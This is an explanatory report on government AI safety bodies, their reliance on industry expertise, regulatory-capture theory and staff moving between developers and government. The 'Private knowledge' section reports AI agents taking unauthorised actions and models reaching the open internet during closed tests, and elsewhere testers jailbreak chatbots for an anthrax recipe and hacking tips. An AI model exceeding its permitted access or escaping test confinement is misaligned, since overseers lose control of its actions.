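# Industry as the main source of technical expertise for government AI safety bodies

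## Government AI safety bodies and what they lack

A government AI safety body is a public organisation that tests, studies or supervises advanced AI models. Britain opened the first in 2023, and the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, Canada and several other governments followed. Some are research laboratories without legal powers, while the European one enforces a law. A few companies, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the technology that these bodies deal with. These developers employ most of the people who understand frontier models (the most capable models of their time), control the computers used to train the models, and decide who gets access to a model before its release.

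Officials at government AI safety bodies learn much of what they know from the industry. They hire from developers, borrow company staff, test models that developers lend them, write standards with company engineers, and read company reports. This can make a public body competent, but it can also lead to regulatory capture, in which the body's decisions serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. How much officials must rely on companies depends on the expertise gap, the difference between what developers and government bodies know and can do. The gap has four parts: skilled people, computing power, access to unreleased models, and private knowledge of how a developer trained a model and how the model behaves in use.

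### The three main bodies and their powers

The British institute goes back to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled that the pace of progress "was surprising even to them". The government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce that April, with an initial £100 million. In November, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. It became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025.

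*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives the reasons for creating the UK's AI Safety Institute. Developers tested their own models, but to no common standard. Most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the top companies, and no one outside them, including governments, could verify the results. Some tests, such as those on weapons, also required secret knowledge that only governments hold. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances. The department said that the institute "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would take no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model.

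The American body has had three names in three years. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The second change followed an executive order from President Trump. Dinner (2026) reported in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* that the order renames AI "super intelligence" across the government. By 12 October 2026,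 Reuters was using the present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

The second renaming changed little in the centre's written mandate. Its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six tasks as the 2025 statement, in the same order and nearly the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The same small office is also "industry's primary point of contact" in the government and is supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

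The EU AI Office began work in May 2024 as part of the European Commission. Its first job was to enforce the EU AI Act, and the Commission added the duties of a safety institute only later, when governments formed an international network of such institutes. CFG's 2024 survey, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, found that the Office was the only member of the network with regulatory powers from the start. CFG put the Office's set-up funding at €46.5 million, which the Commission moved from existing budgets.

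The AI Office can compel developers to act, but UK AISI and the US centre, CAISI, cannot. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explained in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Other US officials do have legal power over developers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models, which cut off foreign users. CAISI is part of that department and seems to have tested one of the models only days before. Yet according to Transformer, its findings carried little weight in the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

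Their budgets differ widely too. The AI Security Institute's website lists its funding as £66 million a year, a little under $90 million. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British sum, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer puts the ratio at almost six to one because it counts about $15 million for the American centre, including $5 million as one year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Both ratios are sound, but Congress appropriated only the $10 million a year for the centre.

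### Skilled people

UK AISI counts more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in total in May 2026, so the number depends on the date and on who is included. Transformer reported that the British staff was more than three times the size of the American one, which would give the Washington centre perhaps thirty people.

The American centre has about as many staff as its budget allows. In May 2026, the Washington think tank IFP estimated what the centre would need to carry out the tasks the administration had given it. It assumed a midpoint salary of $195,200 for technical employees, which is the top step of the highest ordinary federal grade in the capital. With benefits, office space and other overhead, each employee costs about $350,000 a year, so an appropriation of $10 million would pay for 28 people if the centre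 bought nothing else.

British pay is nearly the same. UK AISI staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000). Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 employees. That is more than seven times the UK AISI maximum, and it excludes salary. The comparison is imprecise because a few very large grants can raise the average, the 4,000 include people who do no research, and stock in a private company is worth only what a later buyer pays for it. Even so, OpenAI's stock-based pay for the year came to about $6 billion, nearly seventy times UK AISI's total annual spending.

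Some people join despite the lower pay. The New York Times found that many at UK AISI had turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a government "tour of duty". Several of the institute's leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The quality of the staff is not in much doubt in either country. Transformer reported a widespread belief that the American centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But both bodies have too few such people, and probably don't keep them long enough, since some see the job as temporary.

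Staff numbers matter because testing a model takes more work than giving it a list of questions and counting the right answers. As IFP explained, a model's score increasingly depends on its scaffolding, the software around the model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Testers have to try many set-ups to find the one that brings out the model's full ability. They then have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. A small team can do this for a few models and dangers. IFP judged that a centre with $26 million a year could run basic tests for weapons and cyber risks, but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries.

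### Computing power

The sums differ most here. UK AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, through a national programme that also serves other researchers. For the American centre, IFP set aside 8% of the total cost for staff and overhead, or less than $7 million a year even in its most generous version.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document the company filed before offering its shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and its funds on hand at $131 billion. The $800 billion covers many years and pays for serving customers as well as training models, so it is not directly comparable to a public body's annual budget. A single contract gives a better sense of scale. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for the use of two computing clusters, and either side can leave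 at 90 days' notice, according to the investment site Inter Capital, citing a SpaceX filing. The budget for the whole British programme would cover less than two months of those payments, and CAISI's yearly appropriation would cover about six hours.

How much this limits a government body depends on the task. A government body can test a frontier model without training one, and when officials examine a model through the developer's own service, most of the computing happens on the developer's machines. The New York Times watched a British team break a chatbot's safeguards by sending it thousands of automated prompts until it gave a recipe for anthrax, and a public budget can easily cover that kind of test. But some research requires a government to have its own model, such as an experiment that trains the same model in two ways to see which produces a dangerous behavior. Only developers can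 afford to run such research at the largest scale.

Public bodies can also come to rely on developers for the use of finished models. In October 2026 the British government announced a laboratory, separate from UK AISI, that will use AI to detect biological threats. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £100 million in public money for it and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic in credits for using their models.

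### Access to unreleased models

Testing a model before release gives the developer time to fix faults before they reach the public. But testers need the developer to give them a model it has not yet announced, and neither Britain nor the United States has a law requiring this. According to the 2023 paper, the British institute's work would "depend on access to frontier AI systems". The leading companies had pledged such access to the taskforce, but the department could say only that it would seek the same for the institute.

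The pledge held for most of three years. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, including some that anyone can download, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave both institutes access to its systems at various stages of development, and calls the work voluntary. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been among a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

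There is no total to compare the count of 30 with, though. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The minister replied that the government gives no running commentary on models under test (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so outsiders can learn of a company's refusal to share a model only through a leak.

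In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations did receive it, and Anthropic gave no public reason for the difference. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a fear in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future. The British government replied, as reported in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only the week before.

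One withheld model may be an exception, but the case still shows how little access has to do with money. The best-funded institute of its kind did not get the model, while organisations in a country that spends far less on such testing did. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had a similar experience. It negotiated for months before it could begin testing Mythos 5, and by then Anthropic had released the newer version, which the agency did not get.

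### Private knowledge

Officials who are lent a model in good time and without conditions can observe how it behaves, but the reasons for its behaviour lie largely in the developer's records. These show which data went into the training, what the training rewarded, which faults earlier versions had and how engineers dealt with them. For example, two models may both refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen, one because its developer removed the subject from the training data, and the other because it was trained to withhold the information, which a clever enough prompt may still extract. A tester who fails to get the information from either model cannot be sure which explanation applies, whereas the developer knows.

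Accounts differ on how much of this reaches officials. The New York Times reported that UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how developers train their top models. The institute says on its website that working closely with the companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". Both may be true if engineers explain their general methods in conversation but don't share the records of particular models. But the institute depends on the companies' goodwill and so has reason to describe the relationship warmly, and the newspaper's account fits the known incentives better. IFP, writing about the United States, observed that developers keep much of their knowledge secret because of competition, and that policymakers' briefings are infrequent, high-level and "sanitized".

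AI developers do not always withhold information by choice. The 2023 British paper listed technical complexity, legal issues and safety concerns, along with competitive pressure, as causes of the "large insight gaps" between industry and government. Competition law and intellectual property can also stop developers from sharing information with one another.

The same holds for a model's behaviour after release. Developers can study how their customers use a model, and they see directly what goes wrong inside their own offices. In September 2026 Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its Claude models had reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed, and the public learned the details because the company chose to release them. In 2023 the British department had suggested that its institute might collect data on how people use AI systems, but this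 was only one of several possible approaches, and the proposal included no power to demand the data.

Government testers can find some of what companies don't disclose. In August 2026 UK AISI's testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and its team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of a new version of ChatGPT. Governments also know more than developers in one field. Anthropic credited them with deep expertise in cybersecurity and intelligence, which its own staff could use. Some of what officials would like to know is not known to anyone, including the developers. If Sunak's memory of the Downing Street meeting is right, the developers did not foresee the speed of their own progress.

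### What a larger budget would change

Several proposals would raise the spending on these bodies, most of them on the American one.

| Sum | What it would pay for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million a year | The American centre, under a House bill held to a committee's spending ceiling | Transformer |
| $27 million | The American centre in 2027, as the president's budget requested | IFP |
| $84 million a year | The American centre with every task in the administration's AI plan fully staffed | IFP |
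| $100 million | The American centre, under a draft bill that nobody had introduced by July 2026 | Transformer |
| £120 million | UK AISI, on top of its existing funds | HM Treasury |

Sums of this size would greatly reduce the shortage of testers and of computers for testing, but they would not raise government pay to the companies' level. Giving 100 technical staff the average OpenAI employee's stock grant would cost $150 million a year, far more than UK AISI's whole regular budget. IFP based its $84 million estimate on federal salaries and noted that senior researchers would need special pay rules that go above the normal cap.

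More funding would help close the other two parts of the gap only indirectly. It can make an institute better, and developers have more reason to cooperate with a better institute because they get free, expert testing. Some companies told CFG in 2024 that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work. But pressure from a developer's own government, or the wish to launch before a rival, can outweigh these benefits. Funding also doesn't entitle officials to see training records. Unless a law requires disclosure, the government gets such knowledge when a company decides to share it or when someone who already has it joins the government.

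## How an interested expert can inform or capture a regulator

A developer that shares its knowledge with a government has a stake in how the government uses it, and an engineer who plans to return to the industry may have one too. But officials need that knowledge, and industry involvement alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and was caused by industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, a regulator isn't captured when it makes a bad rule out of its own ignorance or adopts a company's proposal because the proposal is good.

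Both conditions are hard to prove. People disagree about what the public interest requires, and showing that influence mattered requires knowing what officials would have done without it. Scholars know more about how influence works. It can come from money and jobs, a shared outlook, or control of what the regulator knows.

### Material, cultural and informational capture

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (Stigler, 1971), the classic account of material capture, treats regulation as a product that industries buy from politicians. Only the state can force people to pay taxes and follow rules, and a company can profit from how it uses that power. An industry may hope to get subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on rival products, and fixed prices (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*). In return it offers campaign money, jobs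 for party members, and help in turning out voters. Ordinary citizens outnumber the industry, but each has little at stake in any one rule and so little reason to follow it. Stigler concluded that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and run "primarily for its benefit".

Stigler's evidence was thin. For example, he looked at the limits that American states set on truck size and weight in the 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers depended more on trucks, and stricter where railways carried freight over short distances and so competed directly with trucks. Stigler attributed this pattern to the farm and railway lobbies. But as Carrigan and Coglianese point out, thinly populated states have both long rail hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so a regulator that cared only for the public might have chosen the same limits. Stigler's theory also struggled to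 explain why the United States later removed many of the rules that had protected airlines and trucking companies from competition.

Stigler wrote about regulators that can coerce. UK AISI and the American centre have no such power, so they can't shut out a competitor or fix a price. A developer may still value their free testing and the credibility it brings. Later scholars widened the theory to cover industries that gain from weak rules or from none, which fits these two bodies better. Material rewards can also influence an individual official, who may go easy on a possible future employer. Economists have studied this effect by following officials' careers.

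Cultural capture requires no reward. According to the legal scholar James Kwak, whose work on financial regulation Wei and colleagues quote, officials tend to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people in their social circle, and people whose status they respect. In AI, status comes largely from technical skill. One policy expert told Wei and colleagues that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date and claim that the people who really build AI are not afraid of it. An official who half believes this may stop testing the industry's arguments, yet sincerely think their own judgement is independent. Rules on gifts and lobbying do not address this problem, and many of the experts in the study thought that no targeted remedy would work.

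In informational capture, a company shapes what officials know. It can withhold facts or release only the flattering ones. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described the opposite problem, in which companies send a regulator more material than its staff can assess, and the regulator's decisions get less scrutiny as a result. A body with a few dozen employees is exposed to both. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which it knows better and can always produce more of.

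### A model of advice from a biased expert

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) uses a mathematical model to show how much a listener can learn from an expert whose aims differ from the listener's. The model covers what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and that the listener cannot verify. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) works through the simplest version of the model to study financial advisers, and the same version can describe a developer advising a regulator.

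Suppose the regulator must decide how freely a developer may release a model, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (without conditions). The best setting for the public, *x*, depends on how safe the model is. The developer knows *x*, but the regulator knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The regulator hears the developer's message and then chooses a setting *a*. The public's loss is (*a* − *x*)², so an error twice as large does four times the harm. The developer would like a somewhat freer setting, *x* + *b*, and its loss is (*a* − *x* − *b*)². Both sides know *b*, the developer's bias.

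With a bias of 0.05, a developer whose true value is 0.40 would report 0.45 if the regulator believed exact figures. A regulator who expected this would subtract 0.05, which would give the developer a reason to report 0.50, and so on. No exact report is therefore credible, but a vague one can be, because the developer could then exaggerate only by making a large jump.

In the most informative equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone), the developer sends one of three messages. It reports "low" if *x* is below about 0.13, "middle" if *x* is between 0.13 and 0.47, and "high" if *x* is above that. The regulator responds with the midpoint of the reported range, which is about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. A developer whose true value is 0.40 wants the regulator to choose 0.45. It honestly reports "middle" because the resulting 0.30 is closer to 0.45 than the 0.73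 it would get by reporting "high".

At each cut-off, the developer must be indifferent between the messages on either side. With *x* at 0.133, it wants a response of 0.183, which is halfway between the regulator's responses of 0.067 and 0.30. This condition makes each range longer than the one below it by 4*b*, here 0.20. The three lengths are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, which add up to 1. A fourth range would not fit, because the increases over the first range would alone add up to 1.2. The longest range is at the top, so the regulator learns least when the developer reports that its model is very safe.

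The average squared error within a range of length *ℓ* is *ℓ*²/12, and the true value falls in that range with probability *ℓ*. The expected loss is therefore the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12, which is about 0.016 for the three ranges. A regulator with no advice would choose 0.5 and have an expected loss of 1/12, or 0.083. So even a biased expert whose advice nobody can check removes about four-fifths of the loss.

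Yet the regulator could do better by letting the developer decide. The developer would then always choose *x* + 0.05, and the public would lose *b*², or 0.0025, less than a sixth of the loss when the regulator listens to the developer and decides for itself. Delegating does better because the developer's decision uses everything it knows and is only slightly biased in its favour, while a regulator that keeps the decision has only three coarse messages to go on.

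Ottaviani also considered a middle course, which the economist Bengt Holmström had analysed earlier: the developer decides, but only up to a ceiling. The best ceiling is 1 − *b*, and the loss is then *b*² − 4*b*³/3. The formulas give these losses for a range of biases, against 0.0833 for a regulator that ignores the developer:

| Bias | Distinct messages | Regulator listens and decides | Developer decides | Developer decides, under a ceiling |
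|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.27 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0729 | 0.0467 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

Once the bias reaches 0.25, the developer's messages carry no information. Delegation still beats ignoring the developer until the bias *b* reaches about 0.29, where *b*² equals 1/12. Above that, the regulator does better to ignore the developer and choose 0.5, unless it can impose a ceiling. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) extends the comparison beyond this example. Delegation beats communication as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off, except when the conflict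 is extreme.

These results make it harder to say what counts as capture. With a bias of 0.05, a regulator that delegates to the developer favours it in every decision, yet the public is better off than if independent officials listened to the developer and then decided for themselves. Whether this is capture depends on what the arrangement is compared with. The public does worse than it would under a regulator that knew as much as the developer, but better than under the regulator that actually exists.

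The regulator could also hire its own expert. Suppose this expert has no bias but makes errors with variance *σ*². If the regulator acts on the expert's estimates, the public's average loss is *σ*², so an in-house expert beats delegation when *σ*² is smaller than *b*². When the developer's bias is 0.05, the expert's typical error must be below 0.05 to beat delegation, which is a demanding standard, but only below about 0.126 to beat merely listening to the developer. Delegation becomes easier to beat as the bias grows. If the developer's bias is 0.20, an in-house expert whose typical error is 0.19 serves the public better than delegation does. Governments therefore have most to gain from even mediocre expertise of their own on the questions where developers' interests diverge most from the public's.

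The analysis so far has assumed that the regulator understands the game perfectly. Ottaviani also asked what happens when some listeners take advice literally and the adviser cannot tell who they are. If half of them are credulous, an adviser with a bias of 0.05 exaggerates by 0.10. Careful listeners subtract this and learn the exact truth, while credulous ones lose 0.01, four times what they would lose if everyone were credulous. A developer's safety claims reach both skilled testers and busy ministers, and the testers' scepticism may leave the ministers worse off unless the testers brief them.

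### What the model leaves out

Nobody has measured a developer's bias on such a scale, so the figures show how the quantities relate but can't be used to decide what a particular government should do. The regulator in the model knows the size and direction of the bias, but in practice both may change with the subject. A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because its competitors would then have to spend money to catch up.

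The most important omission is evidence that can be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of disclosure, in which an expert can withhold information but cannot lie. In disclosure models, withholding can hurt the expert because a listener can draw conclusions from silence. A developer that tested a system for weapons knowledge and got a reassuring result has good reason to show it, so if officials know the test took place and the developer won't release the result, they can suspect it was bad. But officials can't notice that a record is missing unless they know it exists. Much of the evidence about AI falls between the two kinds of model. Testers with access to a system can repeat an experiment on it, but a statement about its training data is close to cheap talk for anyone who can't see the records.

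Crawford and Sobel's expert also speaks only once, whereas a developer that deals with the same officials every few months risks its credibility if they catch it in a lie. But Ottaviani points to research in which advisers distort their advice even though they only want to look competent. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) notes that people in laboratory versions of the game often reveal more than the equilibrium predicts. If experts do the same outside the laboratory, the advantage of delegation over listening may be smaller than the table suggests.

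The regulator in the model keeps its own aims and isn't swayed by money or admiration. The expert's bias leaves it with less information, which makes its decisions less accurate but doesn't push them to one side on average. Capture happens when officials stop discounting what the expert tells them or come to share the expert's goals. The model also takes the topic of discussion as given. A real industry can influence the topic too, and people who follow AI policy regard this as its main form of influence.

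### Evidence from AI policy

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, including one group interview. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The researchers found people through lists of experts, web searches and referrals, and contacted nobody who worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI. Most interviewees came from universities, research organisations, think tanks and advocacy groups, mainly American ones. The only two from government were a current and a former congressional staffer. Wei showed interviewees a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

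Agenda-setting came up as important in 15 of the 17 interviews. This means trying to steer which problems officials discuss and which solutions they consider. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13. Academic capture, in which companies shape research through funding or access to computing power, came up in 10, and information management, the selective release of facts, in nine. Donations and gifts, the closest to the purchase of regulation that Stigler described, came up in only four.

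The interviewed experts gave several examples of agenda-setting. Companies argue that regulation would let China win, and they publish safety policies that become a template for law. They also influence what officials measure. A researcher in AI ethics complained that companies treat demographic variety in generated text and images as the main test of ethical AI, although it covers almost none of the problems that AI creates. Few of the experts shared Stigler's concern about barriers to competition, which came up in only three interviews. A majority feared rules that were too weak or didn't exist. Most did not think that the industry had already captured American AI policy.

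These counts measure what a small, non-random group of informed people considered important, not how often a practice occurs or how well it works. The interviewees chose from a list the researchers gave them, and people who attend the same events and read the same articles can agree without independent evidence. The interviews took place before any government in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI, so they could only guess about enforcement.

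*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups, from lobbying to the disregard of existing laws, and looks for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and 75 were Reuters reports published around three global AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. The team recorded 249 instances and found at least one in all but 11 articles. The most common groups were attempts to shape public debate and the evasion of laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. The most commonly reported argument in defence of industry's position, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

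The study gives a useful catalogue of tactics, but its numbers depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum's articles and 3% of those from Reuters. The numbers also depend on who coded the articles. Two team members coded each one separately and at first marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, partly the same in 44, and entirely different ones in 35. They settled the differences by discussion, and another team might well have settled them differently. The categories are also broad. A company that exaggerates what its technology can do counts as an instance, whether or not this changed any official's decision. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show that these mechanisms affected regulation, yet they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which a count of news reports can't justify by itself.

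Neither study can show what officials would have decided without the industry. To find out, researchers would need to know, for particular decisions, what a company asked for, what it told officials, what else the officials knew, and what they did. Successive drafts of a rule, such as the EU's code of practice for AI models, can provide some of this information if records of the lobbying survive. A testing body often makes smaller, less visible decisions, such as which danger to study or whether to publish a result.

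### Telling informing from capture

To judge a channel between companies and a public body, it helps to ask who chose the question, who controlled the evidence, whether the body could check that evidence, and whether the body ever decided against the companies.

A developer can steer officials by choosing the questions they ask, even if it answers every one truthfully. If officials ask only whether a model would help a novice build a weapon, they won't learn from an honest "no" what the police or the military could do with the same model. Company engineers may know best how to run a test, and following their advice on that is less risky than following their advice on which dangers to test for.

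Even when every document is genuine, the party that holds the records decides which results officials see. A developer that lends officials a model also decides which version they get and when. Officials are safer relying on evidence they gathered themselves, or on evidence from several companies whose interests conflict.

To check a claim, a government body needs both access and people with the skill to use it. If it has the legal right to inspect but no one who can interpret what it finds, it still relies on claims it cannot verify. It does not have to check every claim, because a developer that cannot predict which ones officials will test has reason to be careful with all of them.

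The record of decisions is the hardest evidence to interpret. For a body without legal powers, a decision against a company may mean publishing an unwelcome finding or advising ministers that a model is unsafe. Such a decision is stronger evidence of independence if the company had something to lose, such as a planned release date. A body that has never made one may be captured, or developers may have fixed every fault its staff pointed out. One harsh decision doesn't prove independence either, because under Stigler's theory a captured regulator would also make rules that hurt a newcomer and please the established companies. The most informative cases are those where the whole industry wanted one outcome and officials had good evidence for another.

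## Company staff in government posts

The quickest way for a government to learn how companies build frontier models is to hire someone who has done it. The recruit brings years of practice but usually has a duty to keep the former employer's secrets. Some recruits also own shares in the company, have friends there and hope to return. How much these ties matter depends partly on who pays the recruit during the government job.

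### Five routes and their rules

| Route | Who pays the person | Main rules on conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent hire from a developer | The government | Officials must declare their interests. US law also bars them from matters that affect their own finances, and for a year they generally need permission to handle matters involving a former employer |
| Secondment | The home employer, which the government sometimes repays | The secondment agreement and the host's confidentiality rules |
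| Part-time adviser with outside interests | The adviser's other businesses, plus any public fee | Conditions that the adviser agrees individually with the department |
| Guest researcher | Usually the home institution or a grant | An agreement with the host laboratory. Guests are not normally government employees, so much of the law on officials' conflicts does not cover them |
| Departure to a developer | The developer | Limits on lobbying former colleagues, for up to two years in Britain. In the US, a lifelong ban on representing a company in a specific matter the official handled |

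Unlike a permanent hire, a secondee stays on the company's payroll and depends on the company for pay, promotion and their next post. Selling shares would not remove this conflict of interest. American law makes this route hard for developers to use. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the main scheme for lending outsiders to federal agencies, covers universities, state governments and nonprofits but not companies. A company's engineer can still work at NIST as a guest researcher while the company pays their salary.

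### Former developer staff at UK AISI

In July 2025 a minister told Parliament that UK AISI drew its technical talent from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others (Hansard). Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI until 2023, when she became the institute's chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser and began to split her time between the two jobs (Markson, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, 2025). Her second job gave the institute a direct way to bring its findings to the prime minister. It also made a former OpenAI manager one of his main sources of advice on the industry. No public evidence suggests that she favoured OpenAI, and her institute has reported serious faults in the company's models.

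Geoffrey Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led research teams at both OpenAI and DeepMind. He joined the institute in April 2024 and became its chief scientist. In his farewell essay, *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that within days of his arrival officials asked him to help word the Seoul Commitments, safety pledges that developers, including both of his former employers, signed that May. Drafting the pledges required knowledge of how developers work, but almost everyone with that knowledge had worked for a company that stood to gain from loose wording.

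Irving also wrote that when he left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he cared about fitted better inside a developer, where researchers had deeper access to models. He later called this "a bad take" and blamed his "AI lab blinders". He argued that safety teams at companies settle on a narrow range of strategies, partly through groupthink and partly because they prefer work that only a company can do. His earlier view resembles cultural capture, and he had dropped it after two years in a public body. This account relies on one person's recollection, in an essay that also invites readers to apply for his job. He left the institute in 2026, for family reasons, to start a nonprofit research organisation, and planned to keep advising the institute.

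The institute's directors, who supervised the staff hired from frontier developers, had made their own careers outside those companies. Oliver Ilott was a civil servant, and his successor, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser who had founded a consumer start-up, took over when Beaumont returned to GCHQ in 2026 (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*).

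### Advisers with investments

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June 2023, when the institute was still a taskforce. Four of his holdings fell within the taskforce's scope, according to *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025). He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged not to profit personally from his shares in Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although officials considered it out of scope.

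The sale price was fixed at the value of the shares in June 2023, when he was appointed, so no decision he made as chair could enrich him through those shares. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and to keep the institute's private information from his outside interests. He remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, but took no part in its investment decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope.

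The price rule is the strongest of these measures because it works without anyone monitoring the investor. The promise about information is much harder to enforce, because an investor who learns in a government post which safety methods work can't forget it when he next values a company.

Matt Clifford, another technology investor, represented the prime minister in preparations for the 2023 Bletchley summit, joined the institute's advisory board that November, and served as the prime minister's AI adviser from January to July 2025. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists his conditions for the adviser's post. He could make no new investments in AI companies, had to stay out of public purchasing decisions and, like Hogarth, had to part with shares in Faculty. For ten weeks after leaving, he also had to stay out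 of investment decisions at Entrepreneur First, the venture capital company he had co-founded.

These terms were meant for an investor who might use public office to help his own companies. They required him to discuss any sensitive information with the department when he left, but they did not stop him from later working for a developer.

### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

Clifford's appointment as Anthropic's managing director of international affairs became public on 2 September 2026, thirteen months after he gave up the adviser's post. The job covers the company's dealings with governments outside North America, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026). He planned to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. ARIA does not test or supervise AI models, but much of the research it funds involves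 AI.

Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made, how they would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by keeping the person out of certain decisions.

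The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied on 18 September. Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July, and in August they agreed that he would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to the company's advantage. Clifford had resigned by the time of the reply. The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work.

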